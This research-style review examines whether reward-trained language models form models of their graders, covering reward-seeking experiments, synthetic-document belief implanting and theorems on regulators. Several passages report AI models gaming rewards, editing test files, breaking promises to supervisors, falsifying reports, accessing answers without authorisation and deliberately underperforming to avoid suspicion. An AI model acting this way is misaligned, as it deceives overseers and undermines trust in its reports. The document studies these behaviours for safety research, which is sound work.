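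The researchers had already found a direction in the model's activations that tracks whether things are going well. They derived it from 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and gets +1 or −1 each time. Using activations from after the player had worked out the rule, they subtracted the average before the point where a paragraph satisfied the rule from the average after it. Steering Qwen towards higher value on mathematics problems made it less likely to backtrack, and steering it towards lower value made it more likely to.

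The preferred word had the highest value on its list in 21% of trials before the word training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. When the words appeared in ordinary sentences, the preferred word's value rose about 25 times as much as that of the other 49 words. These controls, which the 2023 study lacked, show that the training changed an internal quantity in line with the particular preference it rewarded.

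The effect is still small, because another word had the highest value in nearly two thirds of trials. The value also doesn't seem to determine the choice. It rose when the word appeared in the model's own answer but not in the user's list, and artificially raising the value of a word in the list did not make the model choose it more often. The value does affect later behaviour. When Jiang and colleagues told the models to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote code with fewer comments, much as they did when steered towards higher value.

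In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models with actual rewards and also examined them before training. The models moved through a maze of emoji that had no obvious good or bad associations. Reaching a triangular ruler earned a positive reward and reaching a card index a negative one. After training, the direction extracted from moves that led to the ruler was nearly opposite to the one extracted from moves that led to the card index. Steering with the card-index direction made models refuse requests, express uncertainty and backtrack excessively, even on tasks unrelated to the maze. Swapping which emoji earned the positive reward gave similar results.

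The directions had the same effects on copies of the models that had never seen the maze, but in those copies they did not distinguish moves towards the ruler from moves towards the card index. Reward training therefore seems to have connected the two emoji to a sense of success and failure that the models already had. The effects also largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, so a model doesn't need to receive rewards to make this connection. These models could have learned as little about the evaluator as which emoji was good and which was bad.

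## Language models with beliefs about their grader

A language model can learn about an evaluator from text as well as from rewards. Text can describe how the evaluator treats answers that the model has never written. Scores and gradients at the model's own outputs don't contain that information.

### Biases known only from documents

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. They then challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. (Samuel Marks is not the Marks who led the 2023 probing study.) In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights.

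The model learned about the flaws through *synthetic document finetuning*, in which researchers generate many documents that treat a claim as true, then train the model to predict the text word by word, as in pretraining. Here the documents described 52 biases of reward models, which *Diff Mining* (2026) notes were false. For example, some documents claimed that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, or that health advice scores lower if it tells the reader to see a doctor.

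Sheshadri and colleagues then sampled several answers to each prompt, some of them with an instruction to maximize the reward model's score. A classifier counted how many of the biases each answer exploited, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer answers with high counts. They kept five biases out of this stage by removing every example where the classifier found that any of the five applied.

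Sheshadri and colleagues found that after DPO, the model more often exploited both the biases it had trained on and the five held-out ones. It had never received a reward for exploiting those five, so it must have learned about them from the documents. The model had detailed beliefs about an evaluator that didn't exist, since no reward model with any of these biases ever scored the model and the only "reward" was the classifier's count.

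Unlike the gibberish policy, which might have contained only one trick, this model exploited errors that its own outputs had never triggered during training. It could do this only because someone had given it a list of those errors.

The model could already plan how to exploit the biases when instructed to maximize its score, and DPO made it do so without the instruction. Training the model to imitate the high-scoring answers instead made it exploit the held-out biases less than it had after training on the documents alone. The researchers suspect that the filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias applied but the answer ignored it. Imitating those answers would teach the model to ignore the bias. DPO would avoid this because it learns only from the difference between two answers, and neither would have exploited the bias.

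In another test, the Llama model read several news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference of reward models, and then answered a question about a different article. Reward training made it only slightly more likely to follow a preference attributed to a reward model than one attributed to, say, a mathematician, and the difference was within the margin of error. In the original Anthropic model, that difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama model therefore used what it had learned from training documents much more readily than what it had just read in its prompt.

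Sheshadri and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended a film or added needless decimal places. The same feature was active on the documents that described the biases. This suggests that the model connected these different habits to a shared idea, but the researchers only recorded the feature's activity and did not alter it, so we don't know whether it affected the answers.

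### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Researchers deliberately trained these models to exploit their supposed graders. Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary reward training has the same effect. To test whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes about its grader, they needed a way to change those beliefs.

The simplest way to test a model for reward-seeking is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one test, a model from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4. However, a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which models chose the users' preference because they inferred that the real graders would reward that. In such cases, a model that strongly seeks reward looks like one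 that doesn't. The prompts did reveal reward-seeking, but they could not show which of two models had more of it.

The researchers therefore used synthetic documents. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 memos, news articles, training manuals and the like, roughly 10 million tokens in all. The documents describe only what somebody prefers and never show an AI model acting on that preference, because a model trained on such examples might just imitate the behaviour.

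Most of the beliefs concerned trivial points of coding style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a shorter expression called a comprehension. If a model reads that its grader rewards comprehensions and then starts to write more of them, it might be trying to please the grader. But it might also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the documents might simply have brought comprehensions to mind. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European Union law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. The effect was about the same size whichever authority the documents described.

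To separate these explanations, they trained two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader prefers a style f and that users prefer the opposite. The other read the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, define the result as

grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − rate of f (grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f).

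With some invented percentages, we can see how the gap treats different kinds of learner:

| Learner | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when users prefer them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Follows any preference it has read about | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Follows the grader | 90% | 20% | +70 |
| Follows users | 20% | 90% | −70 |

A gap of zero can therefore mean that the learner ignores both parties or that both affect it equally. Other versions of the experiment set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, or compared these other authorities with one another.

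For most comparisons they measured the gap in log-odds instead of percentage points. A rise from 1% to 10% and a rise from 50% to 59% are both nine points, but the first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by only 1.4. Log-odds make it possible to compare styles that a model almost always uses with styles it hardly ever uses.

### Models with known dispositions

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap measures what it should by trying it on models whose dispositions they had chosen. They took gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The training examples came from tasks in which these authorities wanted different things.

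On short Python problems, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. For instance, the version that pleased the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when users wanted the opposite. Results were similar on three more complicated sets of coding tasks, except that the version that was supposed to please users slightly favoured the grader on all three.

The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and separate checks showed that the user-pleasing version had learned its role less well than the others. This explanation is plausible, but a validation test is somewhat weaker evidence when the researchers have to explain a failure afterwards. They also caution that a small amount of supervised training may teach a model surface patterns rather than a deep preference.

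A second check used two language models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood had rewarded the models whenever their code passed a set of tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the grader gap on comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing authorities, rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become reward-seeking faster and more explicitly than Kimi K2.5.

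A model can cheat without reasoning about a grader. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always adds a marker to make the testing program skip difficult tests. They distinguish a narrow learned trick like this from reasoning about what is rewarded, and note that a model can do either without the other. For example, a model that seeks reward may never cheat if honest work earns full marks.

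The grader gap helps distinguish a model that has learned only a rewarded behavior from one that has learned why the grader rewards it. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to change how it builds lists after reading about a grader's taste in list comprehensions. But the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b followed the grader's supposed taste far more than the original did, even though the documents never mentioned editing test files. Its training seems to have taught it something broader than that trick.

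### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from the reinforcement learning that developed o3's capabilities. These checkpoints had no safety training, so they aren't the model that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 versions of each checkpoint on different combinations of beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

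Averaged over the 14 sets, the grader gap grew between the first checkpoint and the last in comparisons with the users, the leadership and EU law. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so reward training did not simply make the model more responsive to everything it had read. On coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, however, the gap between the grader and the users probably shrank.

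A further experiment concerned honesty. The model has to complete a coding task with an editing tool that it isn't allowed to use. It can get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor that it will never use it, so it has to break the promise or leave the task unfinished. One copy of each checkpoint had read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had read the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

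| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the difference between the checkpoints. The difference also appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying regulatory reports.

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. One explanation is that it already believed this, so only the opposite belief could change its behaviour. But both sets of documents contain a lot about honesty, which seems to make promise-breaking less common in general. At the early checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate.

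In one attempt that Højmark and colleagues chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled from the documents that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't finish the task, then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail. It then made the promise and broke it. The prompt contained none of this information about the leadership or the grader.

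The researchers tested several other explanations for the growing gap. The late checkpoint reasons at greater length, but the gap also grew among answers with reasoning of similar length. It still grew when they measured it in percentage points, and when they included garbled answers they had originally discarded. When asked how realistic the documents seemed, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for every authority, so it hadn't just come to find the documents about graders more believable. This evidence all comes from a single training run of one model family.

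### Grader awareness without implanted beliefs

Language models also reason about graders when nobody has given them documents. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), by OpenAI researchers, uses the word *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model has been given. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

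Metagaming became more common during the same o3 training run, in tests of both alignment and capabilities. A narrower kind, in which the model writes that its alignment is probably being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although the training included no such tests. In one scenario, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched more often for a grader among the files it could open.

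A model can metagame without seeking reward, because it may think about its grader and then ignore it. It may also be wrong about what its grader rewards. OpenAI describes how a model could recognize an alignment test but conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, when the right response was to refuse.

Safety training didn't reliably remove the reasoning. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% of attempts at the end of capabilities training to 58.3% in the released o3. On the task with the regulatory reports, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had stopped thinking about its grader on that task or only stopped writing those thoughts down.

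Højmark and colleagues cite two system cards, the reports developers publish about testing a new model. One, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, describes early training snapshots that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's activations, which can carry traces of reasoning the model doesn't write down, also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

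The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that linear probes could distinguish environments where cheating was easy from those where it was hard. This distinction grew over training, as did reasoning about graders that the model did not write down. When Anthropic steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. These effects are better evidence that the model uses the representation than the 2023 probing study provided. They don't quite show that the model estimates its score, since it could represent a grader as easy to fool without predicting the mark it will give.

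Other reports describe models that took the grader into account in more elaborate ways. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In August 2026 METR also described agents whose misbehaviour in an evaluation seemed to come mainly from wanting to learn how they were being scored. Agents like these can look for information about their evaluator, so they don't depend on a gradient for it.

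### Whether training supplied the model of the grader

Reward training might have given o3 a model of its grader, or it might only have taught o3 to use a model it had already picked up from the exams, code reviews and accounts of AI training in its pretraining text. Højmark and colleagues have some evidence on this question. After reading the documents, every checkpoint could identify the grader's preferences almost without error. The checkpoints also recalled the other authorities' preferences well, and their recall did not change systematically with reward training. So the early and late checkpoints had the same information about the grader but differed in how much they acted on it.

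This shows that reward training increased the use of beliefs about a grader. It doesn't show where the idea of a grader came from, because the researchers supplied the beliefs and the earliest checkpoint had already had some reward training. Recall is also an imperfect measure of what a model has learned. After training on documents about both EU law's preference and that of OpenAI's leadership, the version of gpt-oss-120b that pleased the leadership correctly reported EU law's preference only 27% of the time. It was right every time when trained on the EU documents alone. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then gave the one that would please the leadership.

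Part of the change over training was that the model recalled the grader more often. On ten of the sets of tasks, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned a preference from the documents rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. On the four sets where the researchers sorted the mentions by whose preference they cited, nearly all cited the grader's, though the documents described its opponents at equal length. The gap still grew among answers that recalled the preferences correctly, so the late checkpoint also seems to give the grader more weight when it recalls it, although very few of the early checkpoint's answers were left for this comparison.

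Reward training may also have changed the model's idea of its grader. OpenAI found that o3 came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was monitoring or scoring it. Early in training the model rarely used these words, and when it did, they less often referred to anything outside the scenario. Training may have built a new concept for which the model had no ordinary word, but the model could equally have attached odd new labels to a concept it already had.

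By the late checkpoint, o3 had received a huge number of scores from real graders. These graders presumably didn't care whether code used single or double quotation marks, since the choice doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests. Yet the model accepted documents claiming that its graders did care. If reward training had given it an accurate, detailed record of how its graders score, one would expect some resistance. Højmark and colleagues, together with their AI graders, searched the written reasoning of about 21,000 answers from the o3 checkpoints and found no clear case of doubt. The model's idea of its grader looks more like general knowledge, which new text can revise, than like something it worked out from its own rewards.

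Reward training probably taught o3 mainly to use an idea it already had. The Llama model is a clearer case because it was trained on documents about chocolate in recipes before its reward training. The conclusion is more tentative for o3. One could test it by applying the contrastive method to a model that has had no reward training, then checking whether a short period of reward training is enough to produce a large gap, as it should be if the model already has the idea of a grader.

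### Why varied training should matter

A GAN generator or an attack network has one evaluator and one kind of task, so it can learn directly which outputs score well. A language model may train on thousands of kinds of task with different graders. A trick that works on one task may be useless on the next, but predicting what the grader will check could help on many of them.

The blog post *Physics of RL* turns this into a small mathematical model. Suppose the learner reasons about what the grader rewards in a fraction p of its attempts. Those attempts succeed with probability s, and the others succeed with probability l, which depends on skills that are useful only in that environment. The average reward is

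p s + (1 − p) l.

Training adjusts the log-odds of p and l by following the gradient of this reward. The log-odds of p change at the rate p(1 − p)(s − l), and those of l at the rate (1 − p) l(1 − l). Reward-seeking therefore becomes more common only while it works better than local skill, and it does so slowly at first because p is small. The learner practises its local skill in nearly every attempt, so that skill improves quickly and catches up.

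In a simple version, suppose s stays at 0.8, l starts at 0.2 and p starts at 0.1%. In a single environment, p rises only to 0.1004% before local skill catches up. After that, reasoning about the grader does worse than not reasoning about it, so p falls.

Suppose the learner trains in many environments of this kind, and the habit of reasoning about the grader carries over completely from each to the others, while local skills don't carry over at all. Every environment then adds to the same p, but each local skill has to develop separately. With 100 environments, p reaches 0.16% before the local skills catch up. With more than about 260, reward-seeking takes over first, and the local skills stop improving because the learner hardly practises them any more. If p starts at 0.01% instead, the threshold is about 2,600 environments.

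The threshold is inversely proportional to the starting value of p, so it is a straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* also reports roughly straight lines, including in simulations where the environments differ. A model that almost never thinks about its grader could therefore still become a reward-seeker if its training is varied enough.

This result depends on reasoning about the grader working better at first. If it doesn't, adding environments won't help it spread. It might not, since knowing that a grader runs unit tests doesn't by itself produce working code. The result also depends on reward-seeking carrying over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. Arithmetic and careful checking are useful in many environments too, and varied training should strengthen them without any reference to a grader. The post says its assumptions may be unrealistic and suggests measuring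 quantities such as s and l in small language models.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. For example, spreading a fixed total of 10,000 attempts over 100 environments leaves only 100 attempts to learn the skills specific to each environment, while a general strategy benefits from all 10,000.

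Reward training doesn't always produce a growing grader gap. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the contrastive experiment and did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. Olmo's training may have been too narrow or too short to produce the effect, or the documents may not have worked as well on that model. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up.

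Comparing o3 with Olmo can't settle whether variety is responsible, because the two differ in too many other ways. A better experiment would train one copy of a pretrained model on a few environments and another copy on hundreds, with the same total number of attempts. If the toy model is right, the second copy should have the larger grader gap, even when both score equally well on tasks they have practised.

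## When success requires a model: the theorems and the meaning of "implicit"

If no learner could do well against an evaluator without containing a model of it, researchers would hardly need probes or implanted beliefs to look for one. Several theorems are roughly of this kind, in that they show success requires a model. But they concern regulators and agents in general, not networks trained on scores, and how much they guarantee depends on what counts as a model.

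### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that modelling is a necessary part of regulation. They describe three sets of events: S, what happens in the system; R, what the regulator does; and Z, the outcomes, which S and R determine together. They call a regulator optimal when it minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is.

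Suppose the canteen's stock arrives with 2, 4 or 6 grams of salt per pot, and the cook always brings the total to 8. The outcome never varies, so its entropy is zero. The cook adds 8 − s grams to stock that contains s grams, and this fixed rule maps the system's events to the regulator's actions. The theorem guarantees such a rule for the simplest optimal regulator. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's events seen through a mapping.

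The proof is short. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event with two actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so the regulator isn't optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator uses for the same event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and keeping only one action for each event gives a fixed rule with the same entropy.

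This is less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex. For example, a cook who tosses a coin to choose between a spoon and a shaker controls the salt just as well without following a fixed rule. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises the more serious problem that the rule may assign the same action to every event. If the cook always pours the stock away and opens a tin, the soup is always the same, and "open a tin" counts as a model of the stock. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, since a cook who always reaches 30 grams of salt meets it, whatever amount the soup needs.

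For a chatbot and its reward model, the theorem would guarantee at most that the simplest optimal policy gives each prompt one fixed answer, which a lookup table can do.

Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. For example, to cancel a steady hum perfectly, a controller must contain something that oscillates at the hum's frequency. But Ruffini (2025) points out in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that the classical principle covers only linear systems, and that nonlinear ones need further assumptions. He proposes a looser standard, by which a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest program that describes the world by some number of bits, M. He proves that if switching the regulator on makes the world's output Δ bits simpler, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given that output, is at most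 a constant times 2^(M − Δ). When M is 20 bits less than Δ, this limit is about a million times lower than when M equals Δ.

Shared information is an easy standard to meet for saying that a learner has a model of its evaluator. Two networks that learned English from the same text would share a lot of information, even if neither had ever scored the other.

### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. The agent and its environment each have a state. At every step the agent acts, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent's state updates. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty region that their combined state never leaves once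 it is inside.

When the agent is in state x, the observer can then interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states y that appear together with x in that region. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs update consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every environment state that the old belief and the reading allow. They also prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way as always believing that its goal is satisfied. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and they say that the extension to random systems isn't obvious.

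The peaked toy, which ends up outputting 3, shows how little this can require. Let the environment's state m be the position of the evaluator's peak, so the toy scores −(3 − m)². If a score above −1 counts as good, the toy succeeds when m is between 2 and 4. Neither the toy nor the peak moves, so the pair stays in the good set forever. An observer may therefore say that the toy believes the peak is between 2 and 4. By choosing a smaller set, the observer may equally say that the toy believes the peak is between 2.9 and 3.1, or that it is certain the peak is at 3. The toy's output gives no reason to prefer one of these interpretations over the others.

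The theorem also applies to environments other than the real one. The toy would do well under the evaluator that is ten times as steep, so it "has a model" of that evaluator too.

Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and offer a doorstop as their own example. It succeeds in keeping a door open, so the theorem attributes beliefs about the door to it, but these are trivial because a doorstop has only one state and its beliefs never change. At the other extreme, the beliefs attributed to a detective who eliminates suspects change with each clue and reflect what the detective knows.

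So the answer "yes, implicitly" gives almost no information about a learner, because it is true of every learner that reliably does well. It doesn't distinguish a GAN generator from a language model that works out what its grader will check. An informative answer has to describe how the attributed beliefs vary. Suppose a learner must find a peak at one of the whole numbers from 1 to 7, and is told "too high" or "too low" after each wrong guess. If it starts with 4 and always guesses the middle of what remains, the possibilities shrink from seven to three to one, and its state tracks the evidence, as the detective's does.

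### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues reach a much stronger conclusion by requiring more of the agent. Their environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. The agent receives a goal and the history so far. A goal can be a chain of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between chains. The *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest chain. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

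Their Theorem 1 concerns an outsider who can give the agent goals and see which actions it chooses. The outsider can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a probability of 0.5, an agent with no failures and a depth of 51, the bound is √(0.5/50), or 0.1. Increasing the depth to 201 halves it to 0.05. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate at depth 51, the bound is 0.14. The bound is much less informative for rare events. For a probability of 0.001 at depth 51, it is 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the agent's model may not reflect how rare the event is.

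The outsider gets these estimates by offering the agent choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3, and the agent has to press a button to commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens on at most k of the next 50 pulls or that it opens on more than k. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 14 and "at most k" from 15 onwards, because "at most k" becomes the more likely outcome at 15. From this switch, the outsider can infer that the probability is near 15 in 50, although the agent never reports a number.

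Richens and colleagues tried a version of this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

Their Theorem 2 concerns agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal its next action could achieve, we can't derive a useful bound on any transition probability from its choices. The agent only has to pick the action with the best chance of success, and it makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.51 and 0.50 or 0.99 and 0.01.

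Richens and colleagues stress that Theorem 1 proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Of the four tests, the theorem is therefore relevant to recoverability but not to internal use.

### An evaluator in place of the environment

Neither theorem is about evaluators, so extending them to reward training is an argument, not a proved result. Suppose the evaluator is the environment, the learner's answer is the action, and the mark is the resulting state. A transition probability is then the chance that a given answer gets a given mark. If each answer always gets the same mark, every such probability is 0 or 1, and the bound in Theorem 1 is zero.

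A learner that met the theorem's conditions would therefore contain an exact record of its evaluator's marks. Its goals would include ones like "get a 3, then a 9, then a 5" and "write whichever of these two poems will get a 7", and nobody could reliably achieve them all without knowing how the evaluator marks.

A policy trained on one fixed score falls far short of these conditions. Its only goal is a high score, so an outsider can't offer it a choice between goals. The theorem also requires an environment where the agent can get from any state to any other, but an episode of reward training usually ends when the score is given.

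The policy is more like the agent in Theorem 2, if we treat a whole answer as one action. That agent can pursue every immediate goal, and its choices still reveal no probabilities. A policy with one goal gives the outsider even less evidence. The comparison isn't exact, because the policy tries to raise its average score, not its chance of one particular outcome. An outsider who knew that the evaluator's marks never vary could also learn a little. For example, if an agent that wants a 7 writes answer A instead of answer B, the outsider can rule out the case where B would get a 7 and A wouldn't.

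This is consistent with recovering rewards from a language model trained with a drift penalty, because such a model spreads its probability over many answers, while the agents in these theorems always take the same action in a given situation.

So success on one fixed score doesn't guarantee a model of the evaluator, though it doesn't rule one out. The case for a model is stronger when the learner faces more varied demands, such as training with many different graders. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a relevant result about an agent that works in several environments and has to infer from experience which one it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in the two environments at that point.

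For example, suppose one grader wants short answers and another wants long ones, the wrong length loses 10 points, and the agent's average result with each grader is 0.9 points below the best possible. Suppose also that the agent always reaches the decision about length, and that discounting reduces points at that stage to 90% of their value. By the theorem, the distance between the distributions of the agent's memories under the two graders is then at least 0.8, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Someone who saw only the agent's memory could name the grader at least 90% of the time.

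Yamin and colleagues assume that the environments share one reward and differ in what actions lead to, so their theorem covers a change of grader only if we treat the mark as an event in the environment. Even then, the learner may need very little memory, such as one bit for "short" or "long". They can reconstruct how each environment works only if the agent's memory contains enough to estimate values for a further family of goals. A learner that succeeds with varied graders may therefore have to identify its grader without having to learn how that grader would mark every answer.

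### The chess program and its queen

A learner can encode information about its evaluator without any component that stands for it. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) opens with a similar case from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which the designer of one chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

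Cummins distinguishes several ways in which a system can carry information that it doesn't represent:

- A program that tests a circuit's capacitors only after it has verified the power supply carries the information that the power is fine whenever it reaches the capacitors. The information is in the order of the steps.
- Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue station wagon" carry the location of a house, but only in combination with the streets. To find out where the house is, one has to follow them or consult a map.
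- A program can execute the rule "early in the game, move the queen" without representing it. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when someone pulls it but has no representation of a rule about stretching.

The gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers is most like the directions. It gets a high score only from a suitable reward model, and nobody could work out that model's other scores from the text alone.

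Cummins would not call any of this knowledge or belief. He reserves those words for a representation that exists in the system as it runs, is available as a premise in reasoning, and is open to evidence. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, is more permissive. One of her examples is a female cricket that finds a male by his song. The cricket seems to need no map of her surroundings, because her hearing is tuned to the frequency of his song and each burst turns her towards its source. Some philosophers conclude that this involves no representation. Spitzer replies that anything that conveys information about the environment is a representation of some sort, and she adopts Dennett's term *tacit* for those that are not explicit. The disagreement is largely about words, since both sides can agree on how the cricket finds her mate.

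The blog post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* applies Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation to neural networks. A network might store an explicit rule for how a knight moves and look it up, or it might produce legal knight moves tacitly, through a collection of circuits and heuristics with no single component for the rule. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because a network that consulted an explicit representation for every decision would need another one to decide how to use the first, and so on. So even if researchers find no feature that tracks the evaluator's score, the learner may still take account of the evaluator tacitly.

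Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, ties explicitness to how much computation a system needs to extract the information. A score of 7 is fully explicit in a neuron whose activity is 7, and less explicit in a list of weights that the learner has to multiply by an answer's features. On this view, information can be more explicit for one system than for another. For example, the reward behind a policy trained with a drift penalty is more explicit for an outsider who also has the reference model than for the policy itself. *Explicitness with psychological ground* also treats explicitness as a matter of degree, but adds a requirement about the structure of the representation.

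### Where explicit modelling could begin

A scale of degrees doesn't provide a boundary, but Cummins's conditions suggest three places to draw one: where the learner stores the information separately, where it can use the information for other purposes, and where new evidence can revise it. We can apply each to the ten-point learner, which draws ten random points and outputs the one with the highest value of w·y.

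Separate storage is a poor criterion because it depends too much on how the program is written. One version might read w = (2, −1) from a list, while another has the formula 2y₁ − y₂ written into its instructions. Both calculate the same scores and make the same choices, but only the first stores w separately. A program that stores w in a file and never reads it would also meet the criterion. The criterion is even harder to apply to a neural network, because the weights serve as both data and instructions.

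To test whether the learner can use the information for other purposes, we can ask for the lowest-scoring of the ten points, or for the better of two points that a user supplies. A version with a general scoring routine that accepts such requests can answer them, but a version that only ever outputs the highest-scoring point can't, even if it calculates the same numbers on the way. We could ask a chatbot for a good answer that its particular grader would mark down. Asking for a bad answer wouldn't be enough, since the chatbot could write one from a general idea of quality. This criterion is close to the condition in Theorem 1, where success at many goals makes the model recoverable.

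To test revision by new evidence, suppose the evaluator changes to (2, 1) and the learner receives two new scores, 3 for the point (1, 1) and 1 for the point (0, 1). A learner that refits w to these scores gets (2, 1) and immediately chooses differently among unscored points. It matters how quickly the choices change and how far the change extends beyond the scored points, because further reward training would eventually change almost any learner, including the peaked toy if its evaluator's peak moved.

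An explicit model doesn't have to be revisable. A ten-point learner with a scoring routine and a fixed w can't take in new evidence, but it can still predict the score of any point under the evaluator it was built for. If the evaluator changes, the learner's model becomes outdated but is still a model. Revisability seems a better criterion for whether a learner has beliefs about its evaluator as well as a model of it.

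The most promising place to draw the line is therefore whether the learner can use its information for other purposes. This criterion doesn't depend on how a program is laid out, and it matters in practice whether a learner could use information about its evaluator in ways that training never rewarded. By this criterion, a ten-point learner that can only output its best candidate has an implicit model, even though it calculates every score exactly. The line is still blurred, because a learner might be able to use its information for two other purposes or for two hundred.
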